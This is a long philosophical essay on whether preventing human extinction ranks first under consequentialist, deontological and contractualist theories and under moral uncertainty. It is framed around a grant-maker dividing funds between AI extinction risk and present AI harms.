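# Whether preventing human extinction comes first on every moral theory

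## What the claim is and what priority can mean

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an action right, and this matters to anyone with limited money or time to give. For example, a grant-maker who works on artificial intelligence (AI) can fund work to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, or work to repair the harms AI already does to living people, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, discriminatory decisions and exploitative labour. In a simplified case, she has 100 units to divide between extinction risk from AI (E) and present AI harms (P). She knows as much as anyone about what each unit would achieve, but she does not know which moral theory is correct.

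Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character that actions express. On heritage-based views, what matters is what people owe to the generations whose work they have inherited. Many writers say that human extinction is a moral disaster on all of these theories, so someone unsure which is right should still put existential risk first. This robustness claim is attractive because it promises a practical answer without settling which moral theory is right. But it conflates several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

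### Where the claim comes from

The best-known source is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious case, but Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In this report, "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and "extinction" means extinction only.

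Ord gives five grounds for concern, which he went through in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book:

- The present: in almost any realistic scenario the catastrophe would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time, who would also see the downfall of all they cared about.
- The future: it would destroy everything that humanity could still become, over millions of years or more.
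- The past: people today hold a vast inheritance from their ancestors, and they would be the first of some 10,000 generations to fail to hand it on.
- Civilizational virtues: if one thinks of humanity as a single agent, its neglect of such risks is a failure of patience and prudence.
- Cosmic significance: Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or with intelligent life.

Some of these grounds can apply when others don't. Ord imagines a catastrophe in which everybody painlessly disappears at the end of a natural lifespan, which would cut off the future without being bad for the people then alive. He told the interviewer that if any one of the five grounds works for you, you have reasons to care about not letting the future be destroyed. That is a modest conclusion, since reasons can be weak or strong.

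Ord had a reason for appealing to such a wide range of moral views. Earlier discussions often multiplied a tiny chance of extinction by a future population of perhaps 10^30 people, and Ord admits that he always found this argument "a bit like a trick", though he could not identify the faulty step. The duty to pass on an inheritance may persuade many more people than the argument from numbers, which few accept, but it includes no comparable figure to justify giving extinction such enormous weight.

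The other main source is Theron Pummer's *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Pummer replies to people who think that an argument from good outcomes can persuade only consequentialists. He points out that non-consequentialists deny only that outcomes are all that matters. He quotes John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, who wrote that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy." Pummer concludes that any minimally plausible deontology or virtue ethics must include some concern for promoting the good, and therefore strong reasons to reduce existential risk, at least when doing so does not significantly involve harming others or damaging one's own character.

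Pummer extends the argument to egoism, the view that each person should maximise her own good. If a good life needs meaning as well as pleasure, and much of that meaning depends on later generations existing, even an egoist has reason to care about preventing extinction. He sets aside hedonistic egoism, on which only one's own pleasure counts, and views on which avoiding suffering matters far more than promoting happiness, because he finds them implausible. So the agreement among all "minimally plausible" theories depends a good deal on who decides which theories qualify.

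One reader of the post asked whether he should stop giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. Another accepted that existential risk was reasonably important but placed it second to the immediate needs of the living. Pummer replied that he had meant to defend only the claim that reducing existential risk is very important on every such view. He said he had left open how important it is relative to other things one could do, which is the grant-maker's question.

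### Three steps, not one

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary for her problem. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. In the book's example, Alice has £20, enough for a restaurant meal or for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all this but not whether she must give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a moral theory's being correct. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option, according to one theory. Some theories give rough amounts of choiceworthiness, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third, while others only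 rank the options. The term also applies to non-consequentialist theories, because duties and rights can make an option choiceworthy, as good outcomes can.

With these terms the robustness claim divides into three steps:

1. On every serious moral theory, there is reason to prevent human extinction.
2. On every serious moral theory, preventing extinction ranks above the aims that compete with it.
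3. Every sound rule for acting under moral uncertainty therefore puts preventing extinction first.

Ord's five grounds and Pummer's post support the claim that there are reasons to prevent human extinction. Theories can agree on that but differ on how strong the reasons are, so they need not agree on where preventing extinction ranks. Suppose the grant-maker has some credence in each of three theories, with the following invented scores for the choiceworthiness of spending the next unit on each aim. The scores can be compared only within a row. Whether a point on one theory equals a point on another is a separate and difficult problem.

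| | Next unit to E | Next unit to P |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 1,000 | 1 |
| Theory B | 5 | 8 |
| Theory C | 3 | 30 |

Every score for E is above zero, so all three theories favour reducing the risk of extinction. On two of them, the unit should still go to present harms. Present harms can come first for reasons other than indifference to extinction. The person may have caused some of the present harm and owe repair for it, or the money may reduce the risk of extinction so little that a generally strong reason to prevent extinction is only a weak reason for this grant.

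One can also agree that an outcome is best but deny that anyone is obliged to bring it about. In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed the philosopher Hilary Greaves about two versions of a related thesis, strong longtermism. The axiological version holds that, in many situations, the options with the best expected consequences overall are among those with the best expected effects on the very long run. The deontic version adds that one morally ought to choose those options. Greaves thinks it very plausible that the axiological version holds under many different moral theories and decision theories. But part of her reason is that people today might raise average well-being in the far future without affecting how many people live then. That supports attention to the long run, which is a wider aim than preventing extinction,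 and it doesn't settle whether anyone is obliged to pursue that aim.

If every theory ranked giving all 100 units to E first, the grant-maker could choose that option without working out her credences. MacAskill and colleagues note that there is an important objection to choosing an option that is impermissible on every theory in which one has credence when another option is permissible on all of them.

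Even if the theories don't agree, preventing extinction might still come first. Pummer argues that even someone only 1% sure that the well-being of possible future people matters may have to treat existential risk as the most important thing in the world, because there could be so many of them. On this argument, one theory with huge stakes can determine the decision even if the others don't address the question or imply the opposite. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticizes the most influential rule for moral uncertainty because it allows a few theories with low credence to completely determine what an agent does. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) makes the more general complaint that philosophers have so far drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically. So it matters whether someone puts preventing extinction first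 because the theories agree or because one of them has the largest stakes.

### Three senses of priority

"Extinction comes first" can itself mean several things, and the grant-maker would spend her money differently under each.

Lexical priority is the strictest kind of priority. It is named after the way dictionaries order words, in which later letters matter only between words that begin alike. Let *r* be the probability of extinction and *h* the amount of present harm that an option leaves in place. Under lexical priority, option A is better than option B if *r* is lower under A, regardless of *h*. A lower *h* makes an option better only if *r* is exactly equal under both. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a paper on machines acting under moral uncertainty, includes an order of this kind among moral theories, in which any worth on a higher-ranked theory takes precedence over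 worth on a lower-ranked one. In its running example, the best plan is to steal insulin on a utilitarian theory and to wait on an absolutist theory, so the choice depends on which theory ranks higher.

Overwhelming weight is a weaker kind of priority. The person puts both aims on one scale and tries to make *W* × *r* + *h* as small as possible, where *W* is enormous but finite. Preventing extinction nearly always comes first, but a large enough present harm can outweigh it. Partial weight gives each aim a substantial share of resources or influence, such as 60 units for E and 40 for P.

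We can tell these senses of priority apart by asking whether someone would accept the deaths of a million living people in return for a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction. Someone who gives preventing extinction lexical priority has to accept, and would have to accept a billion deaths too.

Someone who gives preventing extinction overwhelming weight has to calculate whether a given cut in extinction risk outweighs saving a million lives. Greaves's rough figure for the expected number of future people is 10^15. If the loss of a future life counts as much as the death of a living person, a one-in-a-trillion cut is worth 1,000 lives, so saving the million comes first. The cut comes first if it is larger than one in a billion, which is still far too small to measure.

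A person who gives extinction partial weight also refuses to accept a million deaths for a one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk, and she would still refuse for much larger cuts. Suppose she counts only the eight billion people now alive. A one-in-a-trillion cut is then worth less than a hundredth of one life, and the risk would have to fall by more than 1 in 8,000 to justify a million deaths. Neither preventing extinction nor preventing other deaths automatically comes first for her. Her choice depends largely on what each unit of money can achieve, and if the first units spent on each problem do the most good, she will divide the budget.

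Anyone who answers no to the test has given up lexical priority, though perhaps nothing more. Another reason to give it up is that almost any way of spending money might shift the probability of extinction by some minute amount, so exact ties would hardly ever occur and present harms would hardly ever affect the decision. Lexical priority also conflicts with continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes continuity as the requirement that an impermissible option stay impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. Under lexical priority, a change of one in a trillion can turn the option with a million deaths from forbidden to required. Some philosophers reject continuity, so the conflict counts against lexical priority without refuting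 it. Overwhelming weight satisfies continuity, but it may give implausible weight to small probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes, a worry the same entry raises about expected utility in general.

The term "lexical priority" does not appear in the sources of the robustness claim. Ord, looking back on his move from poverty to existential risk, writes that the risks to humanity's future are "just as real and just as urgent" as present suffering, and more neglected. Taken alone, that is compatible with partial weight, although he also calls safeguarding the future the defining challenge of our time. Pummer thinks existential risk is arguably the most important thing in the world if future people count even slightly. That is closer to overwhelming weight, but across the full range of theories he claims only that it is "very important".

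### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Some philosophers think the grant-maker's credences in moral theories are irrelevant to what she should do. On their view, she should do what the true moral theory requires, given what she knows about the facts, even if she is unsure which theory is true.

Both sides of the debate over moral uncertainty accept that factual uncertainty affects what people should do. In a case due to Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it, or with B or C, one of which will cure it completely while the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. The dispute is over whether moral uncertainty works in the same way. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that it usually does not. If what people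 should do depended on their moral credences, she reasons, then someone who was certain of a false moral view should act on it and would be blameless for doing so, but holding a false moral view does not excuse acting on it.

Harman's best example in support of this is Bob, a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he gives 10% credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, being cautious would mean breaking his promise. Harman thinks, plausibly, that his daughter would rightly resent this. Pummer's argument from a 1% credence works in the same way, since it lets a view that one thinks probably false decide what to do because of what would be at stake if it were true. Brian Weatherson, as Harman summarises him, reaches a similar conclusion on different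 grounds, arguing that people who hedge against moral error make a fetish of morality itself.

Harman admits that her premise about excuses is controversial and does not claim to establish it. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant probabilities are epistemic, meaning the credences a person ought to have on the evidence, not those she actually has. A doubt that Bob should never have taken seriously then does not excuse him. "Do what the true theory requires" also gives the grant-maker as little guidance as "prescribe the drug that cures" gives Jill.

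The objection is weaker against the robustness claim than it first seems. If preventing extinction ranked first on every serious theory, it would rank first on the true one, provided the true one was among them, so a funder who followed Harman's view would make the same grant. Credences could matter only where the theories disagree about rank, and the discussion below assumes, against Harman and Weatherson, that they do matter there.

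## Why consequentialists disagree about how bad extinction would be

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater. Consequentialists all judge these outcomes by how good or bad they are, but many disagree with Parfit because they count future people differently or expect different things of the future.

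### Adding up future lives

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99% of them would kill 8.1 billion and leave 82 million, so killing the survivors too would add only about 1% to the death toll. But on the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, including the well-being of future people, and the survivors could have descendants for a very long time. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) uses 10^20 flourishing lives as an illustrative figure for a good long-term future. If the survivors would eventually have rebuilt and reached that future, killing them too would prevent about 12 billion times as many lives as the 99% war would end.

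Thomas shows that, by this reasoning, turning a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction into a one-in-a-billion chance of the good future is worth 10^11 lives. On the total view, that would justify destroying all the well-being of everyone now alive, more than ten times over. Little else could outweigh the value of the future in this calculation, but a consequentialist could resist the conclusion by giving weight to something other than welfare, such as the rights of the present generation.

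The sum also depends on whether the 82 million survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. If they might never do so, that war already causes much of the loss that Parfit attached to extinction. The sum also depends on future lives being good on balance, including those of animals. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the usual argument counts the human lives that extinction would prevent but ignores the wild animals that people displace. The numbers of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% over about forty years. If those animals have lives even barely worth living, a planet without people might support so many more of them that total welfare would be higher. The total view could then count in favour of human extinction because of an implication that many philosophers already object to. It ranks a huge population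 with lives barely worth living above a smaller population with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

Mogensen does not claim that total welfare would be higher if humanity went extinct. Wild animals may have bad lives, in which case their decline counts in humanity's favour, and only human technology could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun in about a billion years. Still, on the total view, extinction is as bad as Parfit thought only given an optimistic estimate of what would happen if humanity survived.

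### Thresholds and averages

One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime well-being before adding everyone's together. If the critical level is 10, a future person whose life scores 12 adds 2 to the value of the world, and one whose life scores 8 takes 2 away, even though she is glad to be alive. A long future of excellent lives is still enormously valuable on this view, but extinction would be better than a long future of mediocre ones. Mogensen gives the example of an economy run by software copies of human minds, most of which exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. That future could be very good on the total view, but a moral catastrophe on a view with a high enough critical level.

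The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per person. Suppose everyone who has lived so far averages 50 on some scale and every future person would score 60. A future population ten times the size of the past one raises the overall average to about 59, and one a thousand times the size raises it to just under 60. Extinction is bad on this view because it prevents the improvement, but the loss can never exceed 10 points, however many people would have lived. If future people would also have averaged 50, extinction would be no loss on this view.

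The average view makes the badness of extinction depend on populations that nobody can affect. Most creatures with any welfare have been wild animals. If their lives were bad on average, then adding people whose lives are not worth living still raises the average, as long as those lives are less bad than the animals' were. Parfit had used a similar case against the average view, in which most people live in torment and their children would suffer slightly less. The average view favours having the children. A consequentialist who holds this view may well oppose extinction even if future people's lives would not be worth living.

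### Counting only people who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the loss of the 10^20 future lives doesn't count. Extinction is bad only because living people die and whatever they had hoped would outlast them fails. In Parfit's comparison, the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people costs 8.1 billion lives, and the step from that war to extinction costs another 82 million. The first step kills 99 times as many people, so on this view it is the worse of the two, a ranking Parfit thought was mistaken.

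Extinction can still be very bad if only people now alive count. A grant that cuts the probability of extinction within their lifetimes by one in a million saves 8.2 billion × 0.000001 = 8,200 lives in expectation. If the grant-maker could otherwise save a life for £5,000, the grant is the better purchase only if it costs less than £41 million. If 10^20 future people also counted, the grant would be worth 100 trillion lives, and its price would hardly matter. Someone who counts only present people, but in years of life instead of lives, would pay less than £41 million, since a catastrophe kills people of all ages, whereas bed nets against malaria mainly save small children.

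A person-affecting consequentialist also has much more reason to worry about a catastrophe that might come in ten years than about one that might come in two hundred. A catastrophe in 2200 would kill nobody now alive, and because small changes today affect who is born later, few of its victims would have existed regardless of what the grant-maker did.

### Bad lives without good ones to balance them

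Many people who think we have no duty to create happy people also think we have a duty not to create miserable ones, a combination philosophers call the asymmetry. As Thomas states it, we ought not to create additional people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may, but need not, create people who would certainly have good ones. On this view, in a straight choice between extinction and a future of 10^20 flourishing people, we may choose extinction. Thomas allows that other values might justify some sacrifice for survival, but nothing close to what the total view would require.

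Some critics think the asymmetry has a much worse implication. Any long future will include some miserable people, and according to the asymmetry, their misery counts against that future but other people's happiness doesn't count in its favor. It seems to follow that extinction would be better. This is also the usual objection to negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails and shows why with a small example. Each number is a person's lifetime well-being, and a dash means the person never exists.

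| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | – | – |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 adds only two lives worth living to World 1, so according to the asymmetry it is no worse. World 3 has the same people as World 2, and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses, so World 3 is plausibly better than World 2. If so, World 3 can't be worse than World 1, even though it adds a life not worth living. This gives defenders of the asymmetry good reason to reject the critics' assumption that something bad plus something neutral is always bad overall.

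The defence creates a problem, because good lives that can neutralise something bad can also neutralise something good. Suppose human survival had some further value, such as the continuation of science. By similar reasoning, the additional people might neutralise that value too, and extinction would again be no worse than survival. Mogensen concludes that someone who accepts the asymmetry may have trouble explaining why survival is better, even if every future life is well worth living.

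The asymmetry as usually stated doesn't cover uncertainty, which real choices involve. One proposal is to minimise the total expected harm to the people one creates. Thomas tests it with a coin toss that determines how Eve's life would go if she were created. If the coin lands heads or tails, her life is excellent, and if it lands on its edge, her life is slightly bad. Creating her involves a minute expected harm and not creating her involves none, so the proposal rules out creating her and, by the same reasoning, having almost any child. Thomas prefers a version on which we may create people whose lives are good in expectation. That version permits a risky but promising future without requiring anyone to bring it about.

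### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

Even those who accept the total view disagree about how valuable it is to reduce the risk of extinction. People who give preventing extinction priority often also believe that the risk is high. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk usually weakens their case.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of these terms:

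*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth the century itself plus the future that follows, or *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, as is halving it from 2% to 1%, and even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century.

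If we measure cuts in extinction risk in percentage points, a higher risk weakens the case for making them. Where *v* is the value of one century, a cut of one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%, because whoever survives a dangerous century faces another one. If a century is worth 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20%, a one-in-a-million cut is worth 50,000 lives. That is about six times the figure that counts only people now alive, and far below 100 trillion. A consequentialist who fully accepts the total view could therefore end up with much the same budget for preventing extinction as one who rejects it.

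Thorstad tries several ways of making the model more favourable to prevention. If the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times the present one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of *n*, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth an astronomical 49,950*v*, but only people who think humanity is already fairly safe can use that figure. If the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by 10% in every century, which is more than any known policy could do, is worth five-ninths of a century.

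The reply that works is that risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which its technical power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that a civilisation that survives this period may be safe for a very long time. Suppose that the risk is 20% in each of two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But the value is this high only if the period is short. If it lasts for 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the value drops to 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever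 she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

Ord, whom Mogensen quotes, argues that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so the dangerous period must end within a few centuries. This alone gives no reason to expect safety, because the period could end in extinction. Thorstad finds little other reason to expect it. Greater political unity would help, but the largest countries already contain a sizeable share of humanity, and he estimates that uniting them would multiply a government's concern for human survival by at most twenty, far less than the argument needs. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies will spend more on safety because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that pessimists fear most come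 from new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create danger, since the technology to deflect an asteroid away from Earth can be used to direct one towards it.

Some writers expect advanced AI to end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent that can manage every other risk. This argument matters a good deal to the grant-maker, but Thorstad leaves it out, saying the question is too large for his paper.

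His scepticism also has less effect than it might seem to if someone is merely unsure. Suppose she gives a 10% probability to two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. The 10% cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries in expectation, almost all of it from the hypothesis she thinks unlikely. So the model shows that an astronomical value on the total view depends on a guess about safety in the far future, not that prevention has modest value. She can reasonably question how much weight to give that guess.

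### Whether caution favours an earlier end

All these calculations rank options by expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that consequentialists need not rank them that way. A theory of value ranks outcomes, but people who don't know which outcome will follow also need a theory of choice, and some respectable theories of choice allow them to give extra weight to the worst cases.

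Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. He assigns four possible futures the values and probabilities below, where one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily good human life.

| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
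|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor who maximises expected value would choose the Happy Future Fund, because it adds about a billion units, compared with some 7,000 years of life from saving a hundred small children.

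The result changes under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. On this theory, a cautious person replaces the probability *p* of getting at least a certain value with a smaller number, such as *p*^1.5. Someone who uses *p*^1.5 is only moderately cautious: she would take 72 units for certain over an 80% chance of 100. In Pettigrew's example, her weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while her weight on the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Ending humanity makes both futures less likely, so on this theory she should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

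Pettigrew thinks that less cautious donors may have to do the same. He describes a mountaineer leading seven friends on one rope, so that a fall would injure them all. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, and she has no time to ask. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who puts others at risk of serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so even a bold philanthropist would have to choose cautiously on humanity's behalf.

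One reply is that good futures contain things with no equally bad counterpart, such as great art and science. Pettigrew accepts that this could make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. With the exponent at 1.5, these goods would have to make the happy future about two and a half times as valuable, but at 1.6 even eight times is not enough. A more practical reply is that donors can also improve how the future goes if humanity survives. If part of the money shifts probability from miserable futures to happy ones, a small shift is enough to favour the Happy Future Fund at 1.5, though a more cautious donor would need a much larger one. The ranking also depends on the probability of a miserable future, for which nobody has good evidence. If that future were a tenth as likely as Pettigrew supposes, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would choose the Happy Future Fund.

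One can also reject the theory of choice, or accept it for one's own life and deny that it governs morality. Pettigrew expects many readers to see his conclusion as refuting the assumptions behind it, and he doesn't say which one they should reject. His argument undermines the idea that anyone who accepts the total view must give priority to preventing extinction, though it is hardly a reason to hasten extinction. Two people could agree on every value and probability in the table and still fund charities with opposite aims.

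### Surviving and doing well

If the future could be anything from wonderful to dreadful, survival may not be the main goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who pursue the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok, and wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four" for a utilitarian who accepts the total view and is neutral about risk.

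In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi object to Maxipok with an imaginary case in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered pathogens. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Compared with a future in which survival is certain and there is no such control, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because it removes the risk of extinction and a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

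The rule would be reliable if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because then only the chance of a near-best future would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several arguments for it. One is that any decent civilisation might eventually work out what is good and pursue it. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that there might be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would approach. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so on this view even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make survival bad in expectation. They are less sure about a third argument, that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, making anything short of it nearly worthless by comparison. Even then,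 they say, different groups might divide up the resources of space and only some of them use their share well, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses rough numbers to compare preventing extinction with improving the future if humanity survives. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. He adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so the futures that prevention saves may be worse than average.

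These figures measure the size of the two problems, not how much a grant could do about either. MacAskill admits that work on the quality of the future may be harder, so he claims only that the two are roughly comparable. His 10% is also a personal estimate of how far humanity will fall short of a future that nobody can describe.

Several readers of *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the 2026 paper, defended Bostrom. One noted that Bostrom had offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one wrong answer doesn't refute it, and critics would need to show that people do better with another rule. Another thought that survival was much easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it far harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A funder who can achieve little without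 cooperation has a good reason to prefer the aim that rivals share, even if she thinks the quality of the future matters more in principle.

Part of this dispute is about words. MacAskill uses "surviving" to mean avoiding a near-total loss of value. On Ord's definition, a civilisation stuck forever at 10% of what it could have been has suffered an existential catastrophe, because it has lost most of its potential, even though humanity has not gone extinct. Much of the work MacAskill recommends, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, would then count as reducing existential risk but not as preventing extinction. The grant-maker's E covers only extinction, so a consequentialist could agree with Parfit about the war that kills everyone and still want some of the 100 units to go to a purpose that is neither E nor P.

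## What deontological theories say about extinction

Deontologists can agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people, and still deny that anyone must spend money to prevent it. On their theories, what people must do depends on duties and rights as well as outcomes. The slogan that deontology condemns extinction fails to distinguish a duty not to destroy humanity from a duty to pay for its protection.

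### Causing extinction and failing to prevent it

Suppose the director of a laboratory approves an experiment that adds one in a million to the chance that everyone now alive will die, and a donor declines to fund a safety project that would have lowered that chance by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, each decision adds 8,200 deaths in expectation, so a consequentialist who counts only these deaths should think the decisions equally bad. Most deontologists would judge the director much more harshly, because she has endangered other people without their consent, whereas the donor has failed to rescue them from a danger he didn't create.

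Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, calls the principle behind this judgement the constraint against doing harm. Other things being equal, people have a stronger reason not to cause a harm than to prevent one. Some deontologists, such as Robert Nozick, go further. Nozick treated rights as side-constraints, which limit what one may do to people however good the results would be, though he left open whether they still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. Killing everyone would violate every living person's right to life, so a theory of this kind prohibits causing extinction about as firmly as it can prohibit anything.

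It is harder to say when someone may impose a small risk of extinction. Anyone who drives a car slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, and a ban on all such risks would rule out most of ordinary life. Mogensen and MacAskill extend this worry in the argument that Unruh discusses. Even a trip to the shops affects who meets whom and who is later born, so over the centuries it will lead to some deaths and prevent others. If harms done count for more than harms prevented, it seems that people should do as little as possible. Deontologists therefore need a narrower constraint, perhaps one that covers only dangers that a person's actions create fairly directly. That would still forbid risking everyone's life for private gain. It matters much more for people whose own work creates the danger, such as AI developers, than for a grant-maker choosing between two charities.

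A person's duty to prevent extinction is a duty of aid, and most deontologists think that duties of aid have limits. A passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but he need not give up his legs to do it. Samuel Scheffler called this kind of permission an agent-centred prerogative, because it allows people to give their own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. Other people's rights also limit what someone may do to provide aid, so nobody may rob a pensioner to pay for asteroid detection.

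Some deontologists relax these limits when enough is at stake. On a threshold view, one may not kill an innocent person to save five others but may do so to save a million, and the survival of humanity would pass almost any threshold. Preventing extinction can then justify acts that would otherwise be seriously wrong. This is a kind of priority, but it matters mainly when extinction is likely unless someone acts, and it offers little guidance on how to divide a budget when no option would violate anyone's rights. Strict absolutists hold that one may not kill even to save humanity, so their theory gives the duty not to kill lexical priority over preventing extinction, which is the opposite of what the robustness claim requires.

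### Who could object to extinction

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a deontological theory, gives an unusually clear account of why extinction would be wrong and for whom. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones, a technician, is trapped against exposed wires in a television transmitter room, suffering very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him, however many people are watching.

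Two features of the theory produce this result. People can reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own well-being or status, and not because it makes the world worse overall. Different people's objections also can't be added together. We compare Jones's pain with each viewer's ten minutes of frustration separately, and Jones's objection is stronger every time.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the reasons that concern pain, death and trauma. People who are never born cannot reject anything, and the loss of civilisation is impersonal except where it makes somebody's life go worse.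 For example, a woman who spends her life on a cathedral or a cure that nobody will live to use has a complaint, because her work has lost much of its point.

On this test, the wrongness of extinction depends on how it comes about. Someone who released a lethal plague would give every victim the most serious possible objection. Secretly sterilising everyone would deprive many people of children they wanted and of a future they cared about, though it would kill nobody. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody minded, no one would have a complaint, although on a total view this would be an enormous loss.

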